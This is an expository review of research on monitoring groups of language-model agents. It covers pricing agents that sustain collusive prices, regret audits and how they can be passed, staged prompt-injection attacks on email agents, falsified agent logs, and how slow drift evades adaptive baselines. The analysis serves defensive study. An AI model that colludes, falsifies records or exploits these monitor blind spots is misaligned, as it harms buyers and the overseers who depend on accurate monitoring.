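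Language models that compete on price don't always keep prices high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a stricter market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, which in theory should drive prices down almost to cost. Agents that chose one price per period from a detailed history that included rivals' prices could keep prices high when they competed with each other. Agents that revised their pricing only occasionally, based on summaries of their own past profits, moved towards competitive prices instead. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the result can't be attributed to access to rivals' prices alone. Still, it shows that an auditor needs to look beyond a pricing agent's model and prompt to judge it.

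### Regret as a test

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing the prices sellers charge instead of inspecting their algorithms. Source code reveals little about how a neural network will behave, and a regulator's simulated tests can miss the conditions an algorithm meets in use. The audit therefore relies on a quantity called regret, which a regulator can estimate from records of real sales.

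In its simplest form, regret is what a seller would have gained by charging the best alternative price throughout, given the prices that its rivals charged. Suppose that over T rounds, a seller with unit cost c charged the price pₜ in round t, and that it would have sold xₜ(p) units in that round at some other price p. Its average regret is

R = max over p of (1/T) × Σ [(p − c) xₜ(p) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)]

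Regret is zero at the Nash equilibrium in the market of Fish and colleagues, because neither firm could have earned more by charging a different price. If both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.92, each earns about 34 per period. But if one had charged 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92, it would have sold 62 units and earned about 41, so its regret is about 7 per period. A firm that keeps passing up such a gain may do so because it expects its rival to hold back as well.

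Hartline and colleagues show with an example that this simple measure can miss collusion. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's value for each product is a random amount between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, the sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose instead that both charge 0.66, but the first seller can recognise buyers who value neither product at more than 0.5 and offers them 0.30. Given its rival's price, the first seller earns about 0.178 per buyer, and no single price for everyone would have earned it more than about 0.177. Its regret therefore isn't positive, even though most buyers face a price well above the competitive level.

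The audit therefore uses calibrated regret, which allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. It replaces the single price p with a rule σ that maps each price to a replacement, possibly the same price, and finds the σ that would have earned the most. In the example, the best rule would keep the price of 0.30 and lower the price of 0.66. If the seller had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, it would have gained about 0.013 per buyer, so its calibrated regret is positive.

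To compute either kind of regret, an auditor needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The audit estimates this using algorithms that choose prices partly at random and record the probability of each choice. If an algorithm had a 1-in-20 chance of charging a certain price, the auditor counts each sale at that price twenty times, to account for the rounds when the algorithm could have chosen that price but didn't. Averaged over many rounds, this gives an unbiased estimate of sales at that price.

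The original version required algorithms to charge every possible price occasionally. This would have failed competitive sellers that never use certain prices, for example because they prefer 2.99 to 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement. Where a seller has no data on a price, its method uses the highest regret consistent with the rest of the record. The seller can still pass if its regret is low even then.

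Calibrated regret is interesting for multi-agent security because checking it for each seller separately can secure a property of the whole market. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by departing from the price it is charging. In the winner-takes-all market that Bichler and colleagues studied, a firm in any such equilibrium earns at most the margin of one price step, the smallest possible difference between prices. Best-single-price regret gives no such guarantee, because two sellers can both have almost none of it while charging high prices.

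This is compatible with the argument that local rules can't secure a group. A seller's sales depend on its rivals' prices, so each seller's record already contains some of the information about the group that local rules usually lack. The guarantee also holds only if all sellers pass the audit. A seller with low calibrated regret can still end up with high prices if a rival steers it there, but then the rival should fail.

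### What the audit misses

The auditor usually doesn't know a seller's costs, so the audit passes a seller if its regret is low at any cost within a plausible range. This can excuse high prices. In the market of Fish and colleagues, a firm whose rival charges 1.92 would do best to charge 1.92 too if each unit cost it about 1.53 to make. The true cost is 1, but an auditor who considered 1.53 plausible would find no regret.

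Hartline and colleagues found this problem in simulations of sellers that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The sellers had settled on high prices, and the audit correctly found high regret when the auditor knew their costs to within a narrow range. When the range extended far above the true cost, the estimated regret fell, even though the sellers had not misreported anything and their algorithms had the correct costs. The paper suggests investigating what costs are reasonable in the particular market, which somebody has to judge because the statistical test can't determine it.

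Sellers can also fail the audit without colluding. A shop that uses a poor algorithm may miss out on profit for years, and a shop might hold its prices steady because its customers dislike frequent changes. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since a firm that wants profits can choose from many good algorithms. Their answer is reasonable for conventional pricing software but less convincing for language-model agents, because nobody has proved that these agents' regret will shrink over time. A regulator would have to decide whether to ban them just for pricing badly.

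The audit needs a lot of data, so it is better suited to busy online markets than to goods that sell a few times a week. It also covers only what happened. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the seller passes. They accept this result and argue that observable data can't show what an algorithm would have done in other circumstances. That may be good enough for a regulator who wants to compensate for past harm, but the operator of a group of agents would probably want to know that one of them could have colluded.

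### Measuring coordination

Calculating regret requires costs, sales and a record of prices, which most groups of agents don't have. A more general approach is to measure coordination itself. Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) does this with information theory, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It tests whether the agents' present states predict the group's future better when taken together than when taken separately. The predictive information available only from the combined states is called synergy.

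For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the group's next action is 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one agent's choice doesn't help predict the next action, but someone who knows both can predict it perfectly. Together the choices provide one bit of information, and all of it is synergy because neither choice provides any alone. An observer who studied the agents one at a time would find no connection between either of them and the group's next action.

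Riedl applied the method to language-model agents in a guessing game where they could not talk to each other and received only minimal feedback about the group's result. When the prompts gave them different personas and told them to think about what the others might do, the agents took on more complementary roles. Riedl also compared the groups' data with versions that contained no coordination, to rule out patterns caused by chance or by regularities in each agent's own behaviour over time.

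A monitor could use such a measure to detect that a collection of agents has begun to act as a unit, which is valuable when nobody knows what pattern to look for, but it couldn't use the measure to determine whether this is good. In the example with two agents, the synergy is one bit whether the next action repairs a fault or causes one. Riedl could relate coordination to performance because the experimenter had set a known goal for the game. A monitor would likewise need a separate test of the outcome. A low score doesn't prove safety either. Schroeder de Witt and co-authors warn that harmful coordination can be indistinguishable from harmless interaction even when every message is visible.

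### Whose harm?

Even a perfect measure of outcomes does not settle whose outcomes count. When the two firms in the market studied by Fish and colleagues move from the Nash price to the monopoly price, their combined profit rises by about 23 per period and consumer surplus falls by about 39, a net loss of about 16. But each firm gains, and each pricing agent has followed its instructions.

If emergent behaviour is useful when it serves the people the agents answer to, then high prices set by pricing agents are useful, because those agents answer to sellers. The prices count as harmful only if the agents also answer to buyers, or to a public authority acting for buyers. A seller monitoring its own agent for damage would see rising profits and no cause for alarm. An online marketplace that recommends pricing software to its sellers might worry about legal liability, and a competition authority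 would look at what buyers pay. All three could examine the same trace with equally accurate monitors and still disagree about whether to intervene.

Buyers can also coordinate. If their purchasing agents learned to hold out together for lower prices, buyers would benefit and sellers would complain, but a measure of coordination might give much the same reading as when sellers coordinate. Someone therefore has to decide which losses count as harm, and who may object to them, before anyone can calculate a monitor's precision. The data can show how much each party gained or lost, but not how to weigh one party's loss against another's gain.

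## Which monitoring methods have been built for groups of AI agents, and how well do they work?

Researchers have built monitors that learn how an agent usually behaves, and others that map which agents send messages to which. The most detailed measurements of false alarms come from monitors that watch only one agent.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies on recording and analysing what agents do. By its classification, nine present methods for detecting anomalies. Four of these methods apply to multi-agent systems, four can detect an anomaly while the agents are still working, and only two do both. One of those two, by Vaknin and colleagues, evaluates each agent's part of the trace separately, then combines the results with information about the whole group.

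### Recording the whole group

Monitoring a group of agents requires a trace that covers all of them. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes a monitoring framework with a layer that records such traces in a common format. The layer logs when the application and each agent start and finish, along with every call to a language model or tool. Each event includes measurements, such as the number of tokens used, and information about the meaning of the model's output. The format doesn't depend on the software that runs the agents, so the same monitor could in principle work on systems built in different ways.

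In the example of the two agents that share a folder, this kind of chronological record would show whether the redaction came before the publication. But some influences between agents would still be hard to see. If one agent leaves a note in a shared file and another reads it, the log contains two separate tool calls, and somebody has to work out that the first affected the second.

Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that even in a common format, records of the same type from different systems may not mean the same thing. For example, "agent finished" might mean that the agent completed its task in one system, but that it handed the task over in another. They also point out that the analysis can assign a problem to one agent or one step when it arose in the communication between agents. Private data, for instance, may pass through internal messages without appearing in the final output.

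### Learning the usual order of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for single agents that use tools. The monitor learns what is normal from an agent's past work. It needs only a log of the tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, so it works even if the operator can't see the agent's prompt or reasoning.

One of their test agents helps patients find the right hospital department. It looks up symptom keywords, asks a tool to recommend departments, and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch those two checklists in either order. TraceAegis works out which differences in order matter as follows:

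1. It gives each tool a level based on the earliest position at which the tool appears in any past run. Orthopaedics comes third in some runs and fourth in others, and so does psychiatry, so both start at level three.
2. It adjusts the levels until every past run moves down them without skipping a level or going back up.
3. It splits each run into units that contain one tool from each level. The example becomes two units, one that ends with orthopaedics and one that ends with psychiatry.
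4. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred, for instance that knee pain or arm pain led to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis first checks whether every unit in a new run has occurred before, and flags the run if any has not. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares the run with the learned conditions, which can catch a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. A run that combines familiar units in a new way passes both checks if it meets those conditions, but a run with a unit that includes an unfamiliar tool fails the first check, even if the tool is useful.

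Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested the method on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles a company's purchasing requests. For each, they collected 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs contained an unfamiliar and malicious sequence of calls, and the other half followed a familiar sequence under the wrong conditions. The researchers compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the runs without it. They don't give the number of false alarms, but their figures for precision, recall and accuracy fit a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. That makes it possible to work out the following results:

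| Test agent and language model | Model alone: abnormal runs caught | Model alone: false alarms | With TraceAegis: abnormal runs caught | With TraceAegis: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 233 | 15 | 289 | 10 |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 233 | 6 | 291 | 23 |
| Purchasing, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 117 | 14 | 259 | 3 |
| Purchasing, Qwen3-235B | 226 | 8 | 279 | 37 |

TraceAegis caught more abnormal runs in every case, but with two of the models it also raised roughly four or more times as many false alarms. In the clinic test with DeepSeek-V3, where half the runs were abnormal, 97 per cent of the runs it flagged were abnormal. If one run in 1,000 were abnormal, the same error rates would reduce that figure to about 3 per cent.

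When the runs were not split into units, the F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B, because the model wrote rules that mixed up several behaviours.

In another test at a technology company, staff tampered with an agent that works in five stages to find software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs with an abnormal sequence. Liu, Ruan and colleagues call this 94.3 per cent accuracy, but it is a detection rate, and they don't say how many normal runs the monitor flagged. In one attack they describe, the agent wrote its report before it had finished checking its findings. A hand-written rule fixing the order of the stages would probably have caught that too. The test is good evidence that a program can learn such rules from logs, which saves work, but it doesn't show that the learned rules are better than ones a person would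 write.

### Finding the first faulty step

Operators also need to know where an abnormal run went wrong. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained to identify the first faulty step, again for single agents. The model reads the task and every step so far, including the agent's reasoning, its action and the response it received. It gives a verdict and, if it finds a fault, the number of the step where the fault began. If that is step 7, the system can return to its state after step 6 and let the agent try again, instead of starting the task over.

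Training such a model requires many faulty runs with known errors, so the researchers made their own. They took successful runs from 13 kinds of task, inserted an error at a chosen step, and had a language model continue the run from there. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, which they paired with the originals. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96 per cent and the labelled location in 94.5 per cent.

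Some of the inserted errors made the agent fail, and others made it carry on when the task was impossible or already complete. A third type only made it take more steps than necessary to reach the same result, which the researchers call inefficiency. Agents that check each other's work nearly always take more steps than they strictly need, so a monitor trained on this definition might flag some of the checking that makes a group reliable.

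On held-out runs, TrajAD had a recall of 82 per cent and a precision of 83 per cent, compared with 69 and 79 per cent for the same model without the training. Half of the test runs were sound, so TrajAD appears to have wrongly flagged roughly one sound run in six, which is a lot for a monitor that interrupts the agent each time it flags a run.

Training made a much bigger difference to finding the faulty step. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right step number and described the error at least roughly. TrajAD managed this 54 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the untrained model. In preliminary tests that scored only the step number, models could reach about 71.5 per cent, often by guessing the number without recognising the error.

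Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested the monitor on unfamiliar tasks. They trained one version without any examples of embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment, and then tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score for detection was 83.1 per cent, almost the same as the 83.8 per cent of a version trained on them. But it located the fault correctly in only 38 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for the other version.

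These experiments don't measure how many tasks would be rescued by going back and retrying. The remedy also works only if the system can undo what the agent did, which is possible for a file edit but not for a sent email.

### From one agent to many

Methods that learn from a single sequence of steps are harder to apply when several agents work at once. If three agents each make five tool calls in a fixed order but at varying speeds, their calls can interleave in 756,756 ways, all of which may be harmless. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar order would raise alarms almost constantly. TraceAegis's levels address a small version of this problem by allowing some calls to change places, but the method was not tested on the joint trace of a group.

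Going back to an earlier step is also harder in a group. By the time a monitor finds a fault in one agent's work, other agents may have read the result and acted on it. Resetting the first agent doesn't undo what the others did. Khan studied this problem of withdrawn outputs in agents that share data.

It may not be clear which agent to reset, either. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe work that treats finding the agent responsible for a failure and finding the step that made it inevitable as separate tasks. They also describe DoVer, which tests a suspected cause after a failure by changing the message, instruction or plan in question and rerunning everything that followed. If the outcome changes, that is stronger evidence than a model's opinion about who was at fault, but testing each suspected cause requires another run.

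### Checking routes through a graph

A graph represents a group of agents more naturally than a single sequence does. In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat every agent and tool as a node, and every message or tool call as an edge. Before the system runs, they draw a graph of all the interactions its design allows. During the run, the software builds a second graph of the interactions that actually happen.

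A monitoring program that uses language models then examines the second graph at three levels. It checks each node for behaviour outside its role, such as an agent using a tool without permission. It checks each edge for messages that contain hostile instructions or change a task without authority. It also compares whole paths through the graph with a library of known attack paths.

If a path matches one in the library, the program rechecks the path's nodes and edges against a stricter standard. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a person instead of treating the match as proof. When harm spreads through several agents, the alert describes where it entered, how it spread, and what might prevent it next time, such as narrower permissions.

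The library is essentially a set of signatures for paths. He and colleagues note that treating every unexpected path as a possible attack instead would cause too many false alarms. They therefore have a language model propose a list of abnormal behaviours based on the agents' tools and permissions, and security experts correct the list. During operation, experts review the alerts, look for missed attacks, add new paths to the library and adjust the thresholds. SentinelAgent is therefore designed for adaptive monitoring, although people make many of the adjustments.

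He and colleagues tested SentinelAgent on two systems. One was an email assistant with three agents, which sort, summarise and answer messages. The other was Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose system, which has a coordinating agent and three specialist agents. The researchers staged two attacks on the email assistant and one on Magentic-One, and report that SentinelAgent detected all three.

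In one of the email attacks, a malicious message took the same route through the agents as a message that deserves an automatic reply, so the monitor couldn't detect the attack from the route alone. It also had to examine the reply's content and the address it was going to. In the published record of the Magentic-One attack, an agent asked for confirmation before running a suspicious program and the user agreed, but that approval did not make the action safe.

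Three staged attacks show that the method can work, but they are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and the evaluation gives no false-positive rate. He and colleagues list collusion between agents among the threats that SentinelAgent detected, but all three attacks began with hostile material from outside, so they provide little evidence about harm that starts within the group. The researchers acknowledge that the monitor can make the same kinds of mistakes as other language models, and that analysing the graphs may take a lot of computation in large systems.

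### Scoring agents by what they write and hear

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, also use a graph, but their method calculates a numerical score for each agent. It's one of the few methods that researchers have tested on groups of dozens of agents. After each round of discussion, the program converts what every agent has written, and the messages between agents, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that sent it messages. From the result, it calculates the probability that the agent is under attack or has picked up harmful content from others:

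p = σ(f(h)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the agent's updated list of numbers, f is a learned function, and σ turns any score into a probability.

A simplified example shows how the messages an agent receives can change its score. Suppose each agent's writing gets a single suspicion score, and the network adds half the sender's score to the receiver's. Agent A writes something with a score of 3 and receives no messages, so its probability is σ(3), or about 0.95. Agent B writes something that seems harmless, with a score of −1. If B receives a message from A, its total is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and its probability is 0.62. If the message comes instead from an agent with a score of −2, B's total is −2 and its probability is 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor would flag B in the first case but not the second, even though B wrote the same thing in both.

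This lets the monitor use information that checks of single agents lack, and it may catch agents that have only begun to pass on false claims. But for the same reason, it can also flag an agent that received a false claim and ignored it.

After an alarm, the program removes the flagged agent's outgoing links for the next round, so the agent can still receive messages but not send them. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agents are connected. In a chain, silencing one agent cuts off those after it from those before it, whereas in a densely connected group the others can still reach each other.

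Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained the network on groups in which they knew which agents were attackers. In the tests, the attackers spread false information, passed on hostile content from tools, or drew on memories that contained errors. The researchers measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers. Some of their results, before any discussion and after three rounds of it, were:

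| Model and shape of the group | Type of attack | Before discussion | After, without the monitor | After, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, chain | False information in a quiz | 29% | 46% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3, star | False information in a quiz | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini, star | Hostile content from tools | 3% | 40% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, star | Hostile content from tools | 7% | 17% | 25% |

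The quiz questions required common sense, and the agents got some wrong even without an attack. In the first two rows, the monitor kept the share of bad answers close to its starting level, which is about the most one can expect from a method that only stops errors from spreading.

The last row, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, is less encouraging. In all four group shapes tested, the share of agents that gave in to hostile content from tools was about 3 to 8 percentage points higher with the monitor than without it. The main discussion of the results doesn't explain this. The increase could be due to chance, or the intervention may have silenced agents whose messages would have helped the others resist.

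The method was trained on groups of eight agents and did well in groups of between 20 and 80 without further training. In a group of 65, 12 per cent of agents were misbehaving after three rounds with the monitor, compared with 51 per cent without it. In a group of 80, the figures were 2 per cent and 23 per cent. This is good evidence that a monitor of group behaviour doesn't need training on groups of the same size as the one it monitors.

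It is harder to tell how often G-Safeguard flags the wrong agent, because the main results don't give a separate false-positive rate. In a test where agents had different roles, it recognised attackers with over 80 per cent accuracy. But if accuracy counts every agent, a program that never flagged anyone would score 87.5 per cent in a group of eight with one attacker. The fall in bad behaviour is therefore more convincing than the accuracy figure. All the models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may react differently to the attacks and to losing contact with part of the group.

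Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prevent the first agent from being compromised, and that others may already have been compromised by the time it raises an alarm. The method also depends on examples in which somebody has labelled the attackers, so it suits cases where a few bad agents mislead the rest, but not cases like the forty purchasing agents, where every agent behaved in the same sensible way and there was no bad agent to isolate.

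### Estimating the chance of trouble ahead

Pro2Guard tries to recognise dangerous situations involving language-model agents before any harm occurs, which would leave more time to act. According to *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), it represents an agent's behaviour as a discrete-time Markov chain and uses probabilistic model checking to anticipate unsafe outcomes. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability of moving from each state to each other one, where the next state depends only on the present one. Model checking calculates how likely the chain is to reach a state that somebody has marked as unsafe.

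The same calculation can be applied to a group by defining states of the whole system. Return to the forty agents that share a server, and suppose the operator distinguishes three states. In the normal state N, the queue of requests is short. In the strained state S, it is long, and in the overloaded state O, the server has stopped responding. From past logs, the operator estimates what happens from one minute to the next:

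| Present state | Chance of N next | Chance of S next | Chance of O next |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| S | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| O | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let Nₖ and Sₖ be the probabilities of an overload within k minutes, starting from the normal and the strained state. Both are zero when k is 0. For each further minute,

Nₖ = 0.95 × Nₖ₋₁ + 0.05 × Sₖ₋₁

Sₖ = 0.60 × Nₖ₋₁ + 0.30 × Sₖ₋₁ + 0.10

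The probability of an overload within one minute is 0 per cent from the normal state and 10 per cent from the strained state. Within two minutes, the probabilities are 0.5 and 13 per cent, and within three they are about 1.1 and 14.2 per cent. If the monitor intervenes whenever the chance of an overload within three minutes is above 10 per cent, it will do nothing in the normal state and slow the agents down as soon as the system becomes strained.

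Even if all these probabilities are correct, about 86 per cent of the interventions will come when no overload would have followed within three minutes. That may be acceptable if slowing the agents down does much less harm than an overload, so somebody has to compare the two harms before using a prediction to decide whether to intervene.

The estimates may also be poor because dangerous transitions are rare. If the logs contain 50 minutes in the strained state and an overload followed 5 of them, the best estimate is 10 per cent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 4 to 21 per cent. The model also predicts the same risk for a system that has been strained for an hour as for one that has just become strained, unless the operator adds states to distinguish them.

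For a group, choosing the states is probably the hardest part. If each of the forty agents can be in one of three states, the group has 3⁴⁰ possible states, about 12 billion billion, and a log can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The operator therefore has to use a summary, such as the queue length here, which can reveal only trouble that affects what it measures. A group that started to leak data while keeping its queue short would still count as normal.

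Prediction also has to be fast enough to be useful. Ferrando warns that consulting a language model may take too long for systems such as cars and medical robots that must respond in real time. Looking up a probability in a finished table takes almost no time, but a monitor that uses a language model to interpret every message could fall behind the agents it watches.

### How far the tests go

The four monitors with detailed tests in these studies are difficult to rank, because the researchers measured different things:

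| | TraceAegis | TrajAD | SentinelAgent | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Clinic and purchasing requests | 13 tasks, from mathematics to web navigation | Email and general office work | Quizzes, tool use and false memories |
| Agents watched | 1 | 1 | 3 and 4 | Up to 80 |
| Detection | 96% and 93% of abnormal runs, with DeepSeek-V3 | 82% recall | 3 of 3 staged attacks | Over 80% accuracy in the test with different roles |
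| False-positive rate | About 3% and 7%, calculated from other figures | Roughly 17%, calculated from other figures | Not reported | Not in the main results |
| Cost | Language-model calls to write and check rules, with no running cost reported | A model with 4 billion parameters, with no running cost reported | Not measured | Described as light, with no figure in the main results |
| Useful behaviour of an unfamiliar kind | Not tested | Sound runs from one unfamiliar type of task | Not tested | Unfamiliar group sizes and shapes only |
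| Updates after deployment | None tested | None tested | Planned, with human review, but not tested | None tested |

Each set of results comes from the team that built the monitor, and none of the four papers reports an independent replication. Wang, Zhang and colleagues have published their code, which should make their results easier to check.

The row on unfamiliar behaviour matters most for emergence. In the TraceAegis tests, all the runs in the unfamiliar-sequence category were malicious. A monitor that flagged anything new would have done well on them, so the results don't show how TraceAegis would treat a new and better way of working. TrajAD's test on embodied tasks comes closer to testing this, because the sound runs were of a kind that the monitor had not trained on. But those runs were expert demonstrations by single agents, not behaviour that a group had developed by itself. G-Safeguard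 was tested on larger groups and new patterns of communication, but the honest agents in them were still doing the job that their designers had given them.

None of these tests would show how a monitor responds when agents begin to specialise or build their own tools, as the agents in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities did. TraceAegis would probably flag the new tools. G-Safeguard might not react, because it looks for agents that resemble the attackers in its training data.

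The row on updates shows that TraceAegis, TrajAD and G-Safeguard learned from examples and were not revised while they were being tested. In the tests, they were therefore static rule sets, although a program had derived the rules from data instead of a person writing them. Learned rules can be more detailed than hand-written ones, and an operator can retrain them, but they can go out of date in the same way. Of the four systems, only SentinelAgent is designed to be revised regularly during operation, and its case studies don't follow it for long enough to show whether the revisions help.

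The published comparisons also leave out the most relevant alternative, a carefully designed set of fixed rules that covers the whole group. The researchers compared TraceAegis and TrajAD mainly with language models that had no special preparation, and G-Safeguard mainly with no defence at all. For the clinic test, someone could have written a table of which symptoms belong to which departments, and for the purchasing test, a list of which division buys what. Such rules might have caught many of the same errors with fewer false alarms, or they might have failed when a patient described a symptom in unexpected words.

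## What would a monitor need in order to adapt without going wrong?

A monitor that learns from whatever the agents do may start to classify harmful behaviour as normal once it becomes common, while one that nobody updates becomes an outdated rule set. Adapting safely depends on the detector, the records it receives, the people who approve changes to it and the steps that follow an alarm.

### Seeing the whole group

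A monitor of a group of agents needs to know which agent did what, even when the agents belong to different organisations. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers three ways to provide this information: identifiers that show which agents took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that investigators can study afterwards.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. In one scenario, an agent that collects recommendations from many websites malfunctions, spamming forums and overloading other services. Each service can block the agent, but the access token it issued doesn't identify the agent to other services. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, the company that runs it receives several complaints about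 one ID and can shut the agent down. The ID can also link to any agents that this agent created, which may need to be shut down too.

The scheme works only if IDs are hard to fake. Someone could alter an ID, invent one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures and similar existing techniques can help prevent this, but they don't help when people run agents on their own computers and provide no ID. An agent could also collect several IDs and pose as several agents, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. As a defence, Gradient Institute suggests tying each ID to the person or organisation behind the agent.

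Researchers disagree about how strictly to require IDs for agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose enclosed markets where agents trade with each other, open only to agents whose cryptographic ID leads to a verified legal owner. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a lower rate. Limited experiments seem more realistic for now. *AICID* (2026) describes a registry that records the base model and human operator of AI systems that contribute to scientific work, but the registry is still an early prototype.

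Logs also need protection. Tomašev and colleagues recommend chaining the entries together with hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different value. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone later edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51, so anyone who checks the chain can detect the change. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so somebody outside should keep a copy of the latest one.

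A hash chain protects only what is already in the log, so if an agent makes a false entry, the chain preserves it. METR found small falsifications in some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. An accurate log can also lack the facts a monitor needs. Wang, Sun and colleagues conclude that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, a log may name the agent that opened a file without recording whether the agent had permission to open it.

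### The cost to privacy

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents, unlike people, can automatically keep detailed records of everything they do. These records are useful to a monitor but raise privacy concerns for users. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that if agents act for people in many areas of life, information about the agents may amount to information about the people, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare IDs to cookies, which let companies follow people across websites, and worry that services could use IDs to rank users and unfairly turn some away.

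One remedy is to limit how many records each party can see and how detailed they are. Chan, Ezell and colleagues distinguish summary statistics, records without names and records that identify the user. A monitor could often work with summaries. Investigators could ask for records that identify the user if they can show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator.

### Combining weak signals

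Organisations can sometimes detect a shared problem without showing each other their logs. Suppose four companies have agents in the same market, and each company's monitor measures how far today's activity is above its baseline. To make the readings comparable, each monitor divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much activity normally varies from day to day. Today all four monitors read 1.3, and the alarm level is 2, so none of them raises an alarm.

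The four readings add up to 5.2. Random variation adds up more slowly, because one company's busy day often coincides with another's quiet day. If the variations are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is √4 = 2, so the combined reading is 5.2 / 2 = 2.6, which triggers an alarm for the group.

The companies could instead have lowered their individual alarm levels to 1.3, but this would have caused many more false alarms. If normal variation follows a bell curve, a single monitor's reading exceeds 2 by chance on about 2.3 per cent of days and exceeds 1.3 on about 9.7 per cent. With the lower level, at least one of the four independent monitors would raise a false alarm on about a third of ordinary days, compared with 2.3 per cent for the combined monitor.

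The benefit shrinks if the companies tend to be busy on the same days, for example at the end of the month. If every pair of readings has a correlation of ρ, the combined reading is

2.6 / √(1 + 3ρ)

This falls to 2 when ρ is only 0.23, and to 1.3 when the companies' variations are identical. Agents that run on the same model and react to the same news could easily be this closely correlated, so whoever combines the readings has to estimate ρ from past data to avoid mistaking ordinary busy days for emergencies.

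Pooling can also hide a local problem. If one monitor reads 3 and the others read 0, the combined reading is only 1.5, so each company should keep its own alarm too.

In this example, each company reveals one number a day, which is far less sensitive than a list of its orders. But the number doesn't show why activity rose, so someone still has to look at the underlying records after an alarm. Gradient Institute suggests that organisations whose agents share an environment could agree in advance to share relevant monitoring data, so a common monitor could look for patterns such as synchronised price changes. A neutral party should probably hold the data, because competitors who see each other's prices and orders could use them to collude.

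### How fast should the baseline move?

A simple adaptive baseline is a weighted average of past behaviour. If x(t) is what the monitor measures on day t, and b(t) is the baseline at the end of that day, then

b(t) = b(t−1) + λ(x(t) − b(t−1))

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast the baseline moves. With λ = 0.1, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each day's measurement. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when x(t) − b(t−1), the gap between today's behaviour and yesterday's baseline, exceeds 15.

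First, suppose behaviour gets gradually worse, so that x increases by 1 every day. Each day, the baseline closes a share λ of the gap, then the drift adds 1, so the gap approaches 1/λ, where the two effects balance. With λ = 0.1, the gap approaches 10 and the monitor never raises an alarm, however bad the behaviour becomes. With λ = 0.05, it approaches 20 and the first alarm comes on day 28.

However, a slower baseline can prolong false alarms after a legitimate change. If the company gives its agents a new task, and x jumps by 30 and stays there, the gap on the kth day is 30 × (1 − λ)^(k−1). The monitor raises a false alarm every day until the gap drops to 15 or less.

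| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful drift of 1 a day | No alarm, ever | First alarm on day 28 |
| Legitimate jump of 30 | False alarms for 7 days | False alarms for 14 days |

The slower baseline detects the drift but produces twice as many false alarms after the jump. No value of λ avoids this conflict. To detect a drift of 1 a day, λ has to be below 1/15, and the legitimate jump then causes false alarms for at least 11 days. Raising the alarm level would shorten that period, but it would also let faster drift through.

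A harmful jump of 30 would produce the same alarms. These alarms would be correct, but they would stop after one or two weeks even if nobody had fixed the problem. The formula uses only the size and timing of a change, and a harmful change can match a useful one in both.

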